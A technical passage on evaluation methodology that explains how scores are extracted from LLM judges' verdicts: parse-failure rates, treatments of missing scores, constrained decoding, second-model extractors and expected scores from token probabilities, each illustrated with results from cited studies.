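When a prompt attaches a meaning to a particular score, the judge may quote that number in its reasoning, and a script can mistake it for the judge's own score. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt in which only truly exceptional answers deserve a 7 or higher. In one version, the judge is asked to reason first and then write a line with its score. If the judge writes "This is not exceptional, so it can't get a 7" and reaches the token limit before the score line, a script that accepts any number returns 7.

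*The psychophysics of affect* checked each model's ratings for values outside the scale and flagged models that gave one rating more than 90% of the time. It also marked every rating that repeated the amount stated in the question, and flagged models that did this in more than half of the trials. Another check looked for gains with a negative average rating or losses with a positive one, which would also reveal a script that drops minus signs. These checks show where to look for a fault in the script, but they don't prove there is one, because a judge can really give the same score every time.

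Recording which pattern produced each score also helps. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) did this for 13 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with ten options each. Their script tried three patterns, starting with the phrase "answer is", and took the last sentence of the reply if all three failed. The failure rate, which is the usual measure of extraction, was 0.00% for 12 of the models and 0.01% for the other. But the first pattern matched 99.8% of replies from Nemotron-Cascade-8B and only 72.8% from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The script used the last sentence for 17.1% of the DeepSeek replies. Nowak and colleagues read some of these DeepSeek replies and found that missing spaces caused most of the problems.

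An analyst who finds a faulty pattern can correct it and extract the scores again without rerunning the judge, but only if the script saved the full replies as well as the numbers. *The psychophysics of affect* corrected some values this way, using its stored replies.

### How often judges' replies are unreadable

Failure rates vary widely between judges. In the correct-or-incorrect tests by Laddha and colleagues, the script could read at least 99% of the verdicts from most judges. Llama-3.2-1B did worst, giving no readable verdict 6.0% of the time with 10 tokens and 2.6% with 8,192. The smallest judges also caused most of the failures when the task was to write a score from 1 to 5.

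*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven models and parsed 94.2% of them. Parsing failed for 23% of the smallest model's replies. That model's replies averaged 131 characters, while the other models' averages ranged from 738 to 3,324.

Large models can often give responses that a script can't read, too. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a judge's yes-or-no verdicts, couldn't read 7.1% of 84,088 responses. The failure rate was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B and 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, but only 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two judges produced about two-thirds of all the failures, which an average rate across judges would hide.

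These three sets of figures mostly cover verdicts with two possible labels. A judge giving a score from 1 to 10 has more ways to depart from the format, such as decimals, ranges and fractions, so the rates may not apply to these scores.

### Failure rates on benchmark answers

Researchers have measured extraction in more detail on benchmarks, where a script finds a model's answer to a question and compares it with the correct one. Scripts that extract these answers work in the same way as scripts that extract ratings.

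*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on 15 tasks. The prompt told each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, and a script searched for that phrase. The table shows the percentage of replies in which the script found no answer. ARC-Easy is a multiple-choice test of school science, and GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate science. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

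| Model | ARC-Easy | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.0 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.3 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 98.7 | 83.0 | 6.3 | 54.1 |

Larger models usually followed the format better, but Llama-3 70B did much worse on mathematics than the 8B version. EuroLLM 1.7B failed on almost every ARC-Easy question, yet on only 6.3% of GSM8K questions. A low failure rate on one task therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate on another, even with the same model and script.

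Some of the answers the script couldn't read were correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared the script's results with labels from a large language model that had read each reply in full. People who checked a sample of these labels agreed with 97.5% of them. On MATH, unreadable replies lowered Llama-3 70B's measured accuracy by 71.5 percentage points, and about 78% of those replies contained the right answer. For EuroLLM 1.7B on ARC-Easy, about 29% of the unreadable replies did, which is not much better than guessing among four options.

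The study also found large scoring errors when the script did extract text. On ARC-Easy, SmolLM-2 1.7B scored 79.2 points too low, entirely because the script found text after "Final answer:" but failed to match it with the correct option. Across all the multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points, of which missing answers accounted for 0.5, and it dropped nearly 18 places on average in the ranking of 36 models. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute many such errors to wordy answers. An answer like "B, because the leaves lose chlorophyll" follows the format but isn't identical to "B".

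A backup method that runs only when the script finds nothing can't correct these errors. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested a small trained classifier as the backup. On multiple-choice tasks, the script alone marked 88.8% of replies correctly, and adding the backup raised this to 90.5%. Using the classifier on every reply raised it to 97.7%.

*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports a much better result for its own cascade. In a manual check of 500 replies, the cascade extracted an answer from 98.7% and returned a wrong one in 0.9%. Reporting only the extraction rate would leave out these wrong extractions, though there were about two of them for every three missing ones.

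### Why replies are unreadable

The study attributes 47% of its failures to contradictory answers, 31% to answers buried in very long replies and 22% to breakdowns such as endless repetition of one character. If these percentages come from the same 500 replies, they are based on only six or seven failures.

The causes of unreadable answers can differ between models. *norregel* (2026), a benchmark of numerical values in Norwegian law, used Claude Code to classify 30 unreadable answers from each of three models. All the answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were refusals. Of the 30 from NB-Llama 8B, 13 were refusals, 9 gave a single value in a format the script didn't cover, and 8 were ambiguous or fitted no category.

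A more tolerant script helped only some of the models. It recovered 113 of NB-Llama's 604 unreadable answers but none from the two Claude models. The researchers had taken the new formats it accepted from these same answers, so they kept the original results as their main ones.

Before choosing how to treat missing scores, an analyst needs to know what is in the replies the script couldn't parse. If the judge wrote "four out of five", a better pattern or a person reading the reply can recover the score. If the judge refused to rate the answer, there is no score to recover. If the token limit cut the reply off, running the judge again with a higher limit will usually produce a score.

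### Dropping, zeros and guesses

After improving the script and rerunning the judge, the analyst will still be missing some scores and has to decide how to count them.

One option is to drop every reply without a readable answer, including empty replies and refusals, as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) did. It used a language model to find the answers, with a regex cascade as the backup, and lost only 71 of 102,048 results, too few for the choice to matter much.

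Another way to handle unreadable verdicts is to count each one as zero. A script can do this by accident if it returns 0 whenever no pattern matches, because the code that computes the average then treats the 0 as a real score. Laddha and colleagues use both methods. When the judge scores on a scale of 1 to 5, they drop unreadable scores, but when it answers "correct" or "incorrect", they count an unreadable verdict as a mistake by the judge. For Llama-3.2-1B with 10 tokens, this gives an accuracy of 43.2%, compared with 45.9% among the readable verdicts. For the best judges, the two figures are almost the same.

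The second method makes sense for measuring the judge, since a judge that gives no verdict has failed at its task. It makes much less sense for measuring the systems whose answers the judge rates, since a system shouldn't lose points because the judge wrote "four" instead of "4".

A third choice is to guess. As Nowak and colleagues describe it, the standard script for MMLU-Pro searches for two answer phrases, then for any single capital letter from A to J, and picks an option at random if it finds none of these. With ten options, a random pick is right 10% of the time. That would be fair if the model had no idea of the answer, but the Llama-3 70B results on MATH show that answers a script can't read can be mostly right. The search for a single letter can also go wrong because "I" is both an option and a pronoun, so the script can record option I when a reply ends with "I am not sure".

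The choice can change which system scores higher. Suppose a judge rates the answers of systems A and B from 1 to 5. Among the scores the script can extract, A averages 4.0 and B averages 3.8. The script fails to extract a score from 8% of the verdicts for A and 1% of those for B.

| Treatment of failures | A | B | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 4.00 | 3.80 | A |
| Counted as 0 | 3.68 | 3.76 | B |
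| Counted as 1, the lowest score on the scale | 3.76 | 3.77 | B |
| Replaced by a random score from 1 to 5 | 3.92 on average | 3.79 on average | A |

Scoring each failure as zero gives A an average of 0.92 × 4.0 = 3.68 and B an average of 0.99 × 3.8 = 3.76. This reverses their order, although no answer has changed. Zero is below the lowest score the judge can give, so each failure counts as worse than the worst answer.

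### When dropping failures is misleading

Dropping verdicts that the script can't read assumes that their scores would have had the same average as the readable ones. This is reasonable if failures occur at random. If the judge is more likely to write an unreadable verdict for a bad answer, dropping those verdicts makes the system being evaluated look better than it is.

Dropping verdicts without a readable score can bias a system's average. For example, a judge may list so many errors in a bad answer that it reaches the token limit before giving a score, but write only two sentences about a good one. Suppose system A averages 4.0 on its readable scores and is missing 8%. If the missing scores would have averaged 1.5, A's true average is 0.92 × 4.0 + 0.08 × 1.5 = 3.80, the same as B's average on its readable scores. If they would have averaged less than 1.5, A is behind. Dropping verdicts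 can also make a system look worse, for instance if the judge tends to write "five out of five" in words for excellent answers.

Failures often aren't random. In *AMEL*, the share of unreadable responses differed between experimental conditions by far more than chance would explain. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that a judge that almost never failed in most settings failed often when it had to reason step by step in Greek. If an analyst dropped those failures and compared languages, the Greek results would rest only on the replies the script could read.

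Dropping unreadable judgments can also remove whole items from the data. The statistical model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* needs at least three readable judgments out of ten for each item. In one condition, the judge Gemma-3-1B produced enough readable judgments for only 79 of 150 items from one dataset and 52 of 100 from another.

An analyst can see how much the missing scores could matter by setting them all to the lowest possible score, then all to the highest. If every missing score for system A were a 1, its average would be 3.76, and if every one were a 5, it would be 4.08. For B, the range is 3.77 to 3.81. The ranges overlap, so the analyst can't conclude from these data alone that A is better. The width of the range is the failure rate times the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores, which for A is 0.08 × 4 = 0.32. Lowering A's failure rate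 to 1% would shrink the width to 0.04.

These limits are often much wider than necessary. *AMEL* also filled in its missing verdicts in the two most extreme ways, but notes that neither is plausible, since every failure would have to push the result in the same direction. Leaving out Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two judges with the most failures, left the main effect unchanged to two decimal places. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error* tried counting all its unreadable verdicts as positive, counting them all as negative, and dropping them. For five of the seven judges, the error rate moved by less than 2 percentage points, and the largest change was 6.1 points. If the ranking stays the same under such treatments, the analyst can drop the failures and report how many each system had. Otherwise, the analyst has to recover the missing scores before the comparison can be trusted. These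 calculations don't account for wrong numbers that the script returned as valid scores.

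## Extracting scores with structured output or a second model

A pattern-matching script can extract the wrong number from a verdict. An evaluator can instead force the judge to put its score in a fixed place, or have a second language model read the verdict and return the score.

### How constrained decoding works

Structured output is an answer in a fixed machine-readable form, usually JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. The evaluator describes the permitted form in a schema. For a rating from 1 to 5, the schema might allow only this:

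```
{"explanation": any text, "score": 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or null}
```

In JSON, `null` stands for a missing value.

A judge can ignore a prompt that asks for this form, but constrained decoding enforces it. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token the schema doesn't permit to zero and rescales the probabilities of the permitted tokens so that they add up to 1. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the new probability of a permitted token *s* as P(*s*) / Z, where P(*s*) is the model's original probability for the token and Z is the total original probability of all permitted tokens.

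Suppose a judge has just written the name of the score field. It gives the next token a probability of 0.40 of being 3, 0.30 of being 4, and 0.30 of being a quotation mark, which would start a score in words. The schema rules out the quotation mark, so Z is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. Dividing by Z raises the probability of a 3 to 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57 and that of a 4 to 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43.

Output constrained to a schema always parses if it finishes, though a token limit can cut it off before the closing bracket. The constraint doesn't correct the judgment. If the judge was more likely to write a 3 than a 4 for an answer that human raters would give a 4, it still is, by the same ratio. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which studies small models, calls this problem "wrong answer, valid schema".

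Constrained decoding can also hide problems that free text would reveal. If the schema allows only integers, a judge that would have written 3.5 has to stop after the 3, and the log shows an ordinary 3. Without the `null` option, a judge that would have refused has to pick a number, so a failure rate of zero may only mean that the judge had no way to decline.

### Do format constraints harm reasoning?

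In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models solved problems less accurately when they reasoned inside a JSON schema than when they reasoned freely. The company dottxt, which develops software for constrained decoding, replied that the comparison was unfair. Newer experiments separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate science and logic puzzles, using JSON and three other formats. The table shows the change in average accuracy relative to free text, in percentage points.

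| Model | Prompt asks for the format | Software also enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Across the six open models in the study, asking for a format reduced performance by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it reduced performance by 1.6. Three of the four closed models lost nothing when the prompt only asked for a format. GPT-5.4-nano's large loss under enforcement came from the three formats other than JSON, since its changes with enforced JSON ranged from −2.0 to +4.4 points.

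Nguyen and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about enforcement. They prove that, with the same prompt and the same reasoning, masking tokens can't lower the probability of the right answer if the schema permits that answer, because masking divides this probability by the Z of each step, and no Z is greater than 1. They also tested six Qwen models on joining the last letters of several names. The models reasoned freely, and a larger model then extracted their answers. Constraining the larger model's output raised accuracy for all six, by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

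The two studies treat broken formatting differently, which may explain part of their disagreement. Lee and colleagues used pattern matching when an output didn't parse, so a right answer in broken JSON could still count. Their script kept missing correct mathematics answers, which made the formats look more harmful than they were, so they used a language model to mark those answers. Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it couldn't be extracted in the required format, so constrained decoding could raise the score by making answers readable. Including that gain is fair when the evaluator has no other way to recover a score.

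The worst results occur when the format leaves no room for reasoning. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), GPT-4o-mini solved hard mathematics problems through forced function calling, which requires the model to reply by filling in a program's inputs. It wrote no reasoning first, and its accuracy dropped to 10%. With a looser JSON mode, accuracy fell by 9 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

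These experiments all measured problem solving rather than rating, but they are still a reason to leave room for reasoning before the score when a judge has to weigh several qualities.

### Reasoning freely and constraining the score

An evaluator can use a schema and still let the judge reason before it scores. The simplest way is to put the explanation field before the score field, as in the schema above, but the judge then has to reason inside JSON. In the last-letter test, four of the six models did worse this way than when they reasoned freely and a second, constrained step extracted the answer. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, scored 71.6% when reasoning inside JSON and 86.9% with the two steps.

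Alternatively, the judge can write ordinary text until it reaches a marker that switches the constraint on. With a prompt that ends in a FINAL_SCORE line, the software would let the judge write freely until it had written "FINAL_SCORE:", then permit only a number from 1 to 5 or the word "none". This takes one call, but the evaluator needs software that can turn on the constraint partway through a reply.

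The evaluator can also make two calls, one to write a free-text verdict and one to convert it to the required format. In *Capacity, Not Format*, delaying the formatting recovered 80% of the lost performance for Claude Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. Lee and colleagues found similar gains in writing quality. Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but only 0.5 when it wrote freely and then converted the text. But the second call can introduce errors. SmolLM3-3B, with hidden reasoning turned on, lost 6.5 points when it wrote directly in LaTeX and 12.9 when it converted the text afterward.

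### When reasoning uses up the token limit

Two calls are especially useful with models that reason at length. *Beyond the greenwash* (Northen and Wang, 2026) tests how often models choose irreversible ecological harm when a prompt pressures them, for example with a quota. The standard version of the test gives a model 16 tokens to state its choice. About 95% of the responses from two reasoning models were unreadable because the models used up the tokens on reasoning before stating a choice. A backup that read the choice from token probabilities helped only partly, giving usable results for as few as 1% of items on one model.

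Northen and Wang then let the models finish reasoning and extracted each choice with a second, schema-constrained call. If that failed, they asked once more. This gave a readable choice for 96% to 100% of items on every affected model. It also raised two models' scores on the study's measure of harmful choices, which runs from 0 to 1, from a perfect 0.00 to 0.17 and 0.14.

The method didn't work for every model. In a later test of 11 open models, three newer ones gave a readable choice on only 45%, 35% and 25% of items, and Northen and Wang withheld those models' scores. They attribute the low rates to the models not committing to a choice, since the run had no technical errors. But long reasoning may again have used up the token limit, which was 800, and the lack of technical errors doesn't rule this out.

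These were the models' own choices, not ratings of text, but a judge can run out of tokens in the same way.

### A second model as the reader

A second model can recognize "four out of five" or a revised score without a separate pattern for each. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained small models for this kind of work on 26,900 replies to benchmark questions, each labeled with the answer it gave or with "no valid answer". They compared the models with three evaluation frameworks that use regular expressions, testing them on 4,482 replies to 11 unfamiliar tasks.

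| Method | Answers extracted correctly | Replies correctly marked right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UltraEval (regular expressions) | 39.8% | 70.0% |
| LM Eval Harness (regular expressions) | 67.8% | 85.9% |
| OpenCompass (regular expressions) | 74.4% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4 | 69.6% | 84.2% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.2% | 97.6% |

OpenCompass and UltraEval handled only two of the four answer types, so their figures cover fewer and, in one sense, easier replies. The frameworks did better on another test set, where the prompts told the models how to phrase the final answer. For instance, LM Eval Harness extracted 81.1% of the answers in that set correctly.

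The right-hand column is higher because some extraction errors don't change a benchmark score. If the correct option is A and the model chose B, a script that reads C still marks the reply wrong. But misreading a rating of 3 as a 2 always changes the average, so the left-hand column is more relevant to rating extraction.

GPT-4's result is now mainly of historical interest. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, includes a more recent comparison. The researchers sampled 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and collected answers from three models. A person marked whether each of the 1,200 answers matched the reference. The researchers repeated the marking with regular expressions and with three large language models, whose verdicts they averaged. The table gives the resulting accuracy on two of the benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school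 mathematics).

| Benchmark and model | Regular expressions | Language models | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B | 84.0% | 88.7% | 89.0% |
| MMLU, Qwen-3-32B | 79.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| MMLU, Gemma-3-27B | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.3-70B | 57.0% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K, Qwen-3-32B | 59.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GSM8K, Gemma-3-27B | 82.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |

On MMLU, Gemma scored slightly higher than Qwen when the answers were marked with regular expressions, but five points lower when a person marked them. Across the four benchmarks, the correlation with the person's marks ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 for regular expressions and from 0.97 to 1.00 for the language models.

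The language models in this comparison saw the question and the reference answer, so they were comparing replies with the reference as well as reading them. They marked replies much as a person would, but the comparison didn't test how accurately they would copy a rating out of a verdict without a reference.

The second model doesn't have to be large, but a very small one needs training. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used Qwen-3 0.6B to mark MMLU answers against a reference, it was right 50.2% of the time, compared with 88.1% for regular expressions. Training on labeled examples raised its accuracy to 94.3%. Their own trained 210-million-parameter classifier reached 98.5% and took about a fifth of a second per reply on a laptop processor.

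### How a second model can go wrong

An extractor that is given the essay along with the judge's verdict may score the essay itself instead of extracting the judge's score. The evaluator should therefore give it only the verdict and the scale. A few planted verdicts can test for this problem, such as warm praise followed by "Score: 2". If the extractor returns 4, it is making its own judgment instead of copying the stated score.

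MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, the documentation for a benchmark of measurements on medical images, describes a careful version of this set-up in which the extractor never sees the image or the correct value. The extractor has to quote the sentence that contains the answer. A script then checks that the quote occurs in the original reply and reads the digits from the quote, so the extractor can't add a number that the first model never wrote. On tumor measurements, the share of Llama-3.2-11B's replies with a readable answer rose from 14.5% to 97.9%.

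An extractor can quote the verdict accurately and still return a number that isn't the score. For example, it could take the 2 from "The answer has 2 weak points". A quote check would miss this error, so someone has to read a sample of the quotes.

An extractor can also produce a score for a verdict that has none, especially if its output format permits only numbers. The prompt and any schema should therefore include an option such as NONE. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, the extractor has to return NONE when a model refuses, asks for clarification or lists several options in order. The study combines the extractor with regular expressions in a hybrid cascade, which it describes as running the regular expressions first on one benchmark and the language model first on others.

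When the extractor correctly returns NONE, a pattern that runs afterwards can override it. For example, one of the study's backup patterns takes the first letter after the word "answer", in upper or lower case, so it would extract option B from "I can't answer because the question is unclear". It is safer to keep NONE as the result and use patterns only when the extractor crashes or returns something invalid.

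A person checked 1,280 items from this study and disagreed with the extraction on 17, or 1.3%. Apart from a random sample of 100 free-text answers, the checked items were all ones the pipeline had marked as wrong or unreadable, so the check could find correct answers the pipeline had missed but few of the wrong answers it had misread as correct. For ratings, a random sample of all verdicts is better, because an extraction error can make a score too high or too low.

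MedVision warns that the extractor's output can change between runs, even at a temperature of zero on identical hardware, because of small numerical differences in the computation. It recommends keeping the extractor's saved output as the official record instead of expecting a rerun to match. Its software also stores a fingerprint of the prompt and token limit with each result, and does not allow results from different versions to be mixed.

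### Choosing a method and recording it

If the judge hasn't run yet, the evaluator should let it reason freely and constrain only the score, with an option for no score. If the software can't switch from free to constrained output partway through a reply, a second, constrained call can extract the score, but this costs more. For a simple check against a reference, a single constrained verdict may be enough.

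If the verdicts already exist, a strict pattern should come first, because it takes little compute and is repeatable. A second model can then read every verdict, including those the pattern matched, and supply the missing scores. A person should look at any verdict where the two methods disagree.

Each score should have a tag showing how the evaluator obtained it. Northen and Wang tag every item as structured, follow-up or fail. In their test of open models, all 240 choices from Mistral-Small-3.2 came from the structured call. For GLM-4.5-Air, 236 came from the follow-up and the other 4 failed. Reporting only the share of readable answers would hide this difference, because it is close to 100% for both models.

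MedVision separates replies that state no answer from those its pipeline couldn't process, so that a fault in the extractor doesn't count as a refusal by the model. For ratings, the record should also include the full verdict, the extractor's name and prompt version, and the sentence that contains the score. An analyst can then average each system's scores separately for each extraction method. If one system leads only among scores that the second model supplied, the analyst should read those verdicts before accepting the ranking.

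## Computing scores from token probabilities

An evaluator who can see a judge's token probabilities doesn't need to extract a score from prose. If the prompt asks for a number from 1 to 5 and nothing else, the judge assigns a probability to each of the five digits as soon as it has processed the prompt. A program can calculate a score from these probabilities before the judge writes anything. This involves no random sampling, so a rerun gives the same score apart from small numerical differences.

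### The expected score

The usual way to turn the probabilities into one number is the expected score, the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability. G-Eval (2023) uses this formula, in which *s* is a score and p(*s*) is the probability the judge gives it:

expected score = Σ *s* × p(*s*)

Suppose a judge gives these probabilities for two answers:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Likeliest score | Expected score |
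|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 4 | 3.68 |
| Second answer | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.28 |

For the first answer, the sum is 0.02 × 1 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.68. A judge that always writes its most likely score would give both answers a 4. The expected score puts the second answer 0.6 points ahead, because the judge gives it twice the first answer's probability of a 5 and a much lower probability of a 3.

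The formula gives a true average only if the probabilities of the scores add up to 1. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, point out that G-Eval doesn't guarantee this, because tokens other than scores take some of the probability. If words such as "The" took 40% and the five scores shared the rest in the same proportions as for the first answer, the formula would give 0.6 × 3.68 = 2.21. Renormalizing, which divides each score's probability by the total for all five, as constrained decoding does, restores the 3.68 but hides that the judge might have written something other than a score.

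For a yes-or-no criterion, the program can use the probability of "yes" as the score. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". Two answers with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 would normally both get a written "yes", which hides the difference between them.

### How much the expected score helps

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the expected score with the most likely score. Four language models judged pairs of answers for which people's preferences were known, and a method earned one point for picking the preferred answer and half a point for a tie. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, which varied in judge, dataset, prompt and form of judging.

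The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 such pairs, when the judges rated each answer separately from 1 to 9.

| Judge | Likeliest score, with reasoning | Expected score, with reasoning | Likeliest score, no reasoning | Expected score, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
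| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Most of the gain from using the expected score comes from breaking ties. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B gave both answers the same most likely score in 35% of pairs, and in those pairs the expected score favored the right answer 69% of the time. If each tie counts as half correct, breaking them adds 0.35 × (0.69 − 0.50), or about 6.7 percentage points, out of a total gain of 7.1. A longer scale helped less. On a 99-point scale, the most likely scores still tied in 24% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-4o's ties rose from 17% to 20%.

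A single sampled score also contains noise that the expected score avoids. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* drew ten scores per response from each of 12 judges. For the two least stable judges, Prometheus 7B and Llama 8B, only 40% to 50% of the scores matched the most frequent one. Using expected scores raised average accuracy on ten sets of paired answers from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 74% to 80% for Phi-4. But the correlation with reference ratings of single answers hardly changed, going from 0.61 to 0.60 for Llama 3.3 70B and staying at 0.59 for Phi-4. The expected score therefore seems to help most with ranking answers of similar quality.

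*TrustJudge* measured how often a judge's ratings conflict with its own direct comparisons. With ordinary ratings from 1 to 5, Llama-3.1-70B's ratings and comparisons conflicted on 23.32% of pairs. A G-Eval-style sum of probabilities reduced this to 15.77%, and the full method, which uses a 100-point scale and renormalizes the probabilities, reduced it to 14.89%. Part of the improvement comes from counting two equal ratings as a conflict when the comparison has a winner. Accuracy improved much less. On the five-point scale, the new score was closer to the human-checked score than the ordinary rating was in 51.8% of cases.

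The method's printed formula applies an exponential function to the probabilities before renormalizing. This works if the inputs are log probabilities, but using the probabilities themselves flattens the distribution. The two answers in the first table would then score 3.13 and 3.26 instead of 3.68 and 4.28.

### Pooling the distributions of several judges

An evaluator with several judges can combine their full score distributions before calculating a score. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) did this with six small open models in *JudgeMoE*. They first confirmed that expected scores usually agreed with human ratings better than the most likely scores. Each of the five scales they tried, from 1–3 to 1–100, gave the best results for at least one combination of judge and dataset, so none was best overall.

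JudgeMoE learns from human-rated examples how much weight to give each judge on each item. For every possible score, it takes a weighted geometric mean of the judges' probabilities, then calculates the expected score from the result. Averaged over ten combinations of dataset and scale, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.383, compared with 0.304 when all judges had equal weight. The best single judge for each combination averaged 0.341, and JudgeMoE's lead over it could be due to chance. With six more combinations, the lead averaged 0.039 and was statistically significant.

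A geometric mean gives one bad judge a lot of influence. If two equally weighted judges assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001 to a score of 4, the ordinary average is 0.30 but the geometric mean is 0.02. On translations rated from 1 to 5, JudgeMoE using all six judges reached a correlation of 0.04, while the best single judge reached 0.14. Keeping only two judges and retraining raised JudgeMoE's correlation to 0.16.

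Liu and colleagues also varied the inputs to the program that combines the judges. The average correlation was 0.263 with only the most likely scores, 0.310 with only the expected scores and 0.367 with both. Adding other summaries of the distributions, such as the judge's confidence, raised it to 0.378, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance.

### Why reasoning narrows the distribution

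Wang and colleagues used expected scores from ratings in 40 cases, and prompts without reasoning did better than prompts with it in 30 of them. They attribute this to a narrower spread of scores after reasoning. When GPT-4o rated RewardBench answers on a nine-point scale, the standard deviation of its score distribution averaged 0.82 points without reasoning and 0.31 after a written explanation.

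The distribution over scores narrows when the judge writes an explanation first, because the score probabilities then depend on that explanation. Suppose half of the explanations a judge might write criticize a missing detail and half don't. After a critical explanation, the judge assigns a probability of 0.95 to a score of 3 and 0.05 to a score of 4, for an expected score of 3.05. After the other kind, the probabilities are reversed and the expected score is 3.95. The probabilities after any one explanation therefore make the judge look nearly certain, although the other kind of explanation would have moved the expected score by 0.9. Averaging over both kinds gives 3.5.

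Reasoning usually helped the judges, especially the smaller models, when they had to pick the better of two answers instead of rating them. Without it, Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy on MT-Bench fell from 75.4% to 33.4%. GPT-4o was an exception on RewardBench, where it did slightly better without reasoning. Skipping the reasoning to preserve the spread in token probabilities is therefore worthwhile only if the judge can assess the text without writing out its reasons.

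### Finding the token that carries the score

If the judge writes anything before the score, the program has to find the token that contains the score. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) shows the output for the reply "Score: 3\*", which had five tokens: "Score", the colon, a space, the 3, and an asterisk with line breaks. At the fourth token, the 3 had a log-probability (the natural logarithm of the probability) of −0.0032, which is a probability of 0.997. A 2 had a probability of 0.003 and a 4 had 0.00005, so the expected score was almost exactly 3. At the first token, "Score" had a probability of 0.77 and the digit 3 had 0.0006, so reading that position would have given almost no information about the rating.

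When the model writes a long explanation before its score, the program can find the score by searching for a marker. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that assess images as well as text, uses a list of patterns tried in order, starting with "Score:" and ending with the last digit from 1 to 5 in the reply. A manual check of 300 replies found no errors.

A score can also be longer than one token. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used Qwen2.5-72B to rate replies from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment with human values. A test before the main run showed that the judge's first token was almost always a single digit. A program that read only this token would have turned a coherence score of 85 into an 8. Because the study discards replies with a coherence score below 50, the program would have discarded every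 reply without any error message. Nadaf switched to constrained decoding, which returned whole numbers but lost the finer detail of an expected score. In one set of 2,100 replies, the alignment scores took only ten values, all multiples of five.

A program can compute the probability of a two-digit score by multiplying the probabilities of its digits, as *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) does. If the first digit is 8 with probability 0.9, and the next is 5 with probability 0.7 given that 8, the probability of 85 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The program counts an 8 as a complete answer only if the reply ends there. To get the full distribution, it also needs the second-digit probabilities for first digits the judge didn't write, which can take several extra requests.

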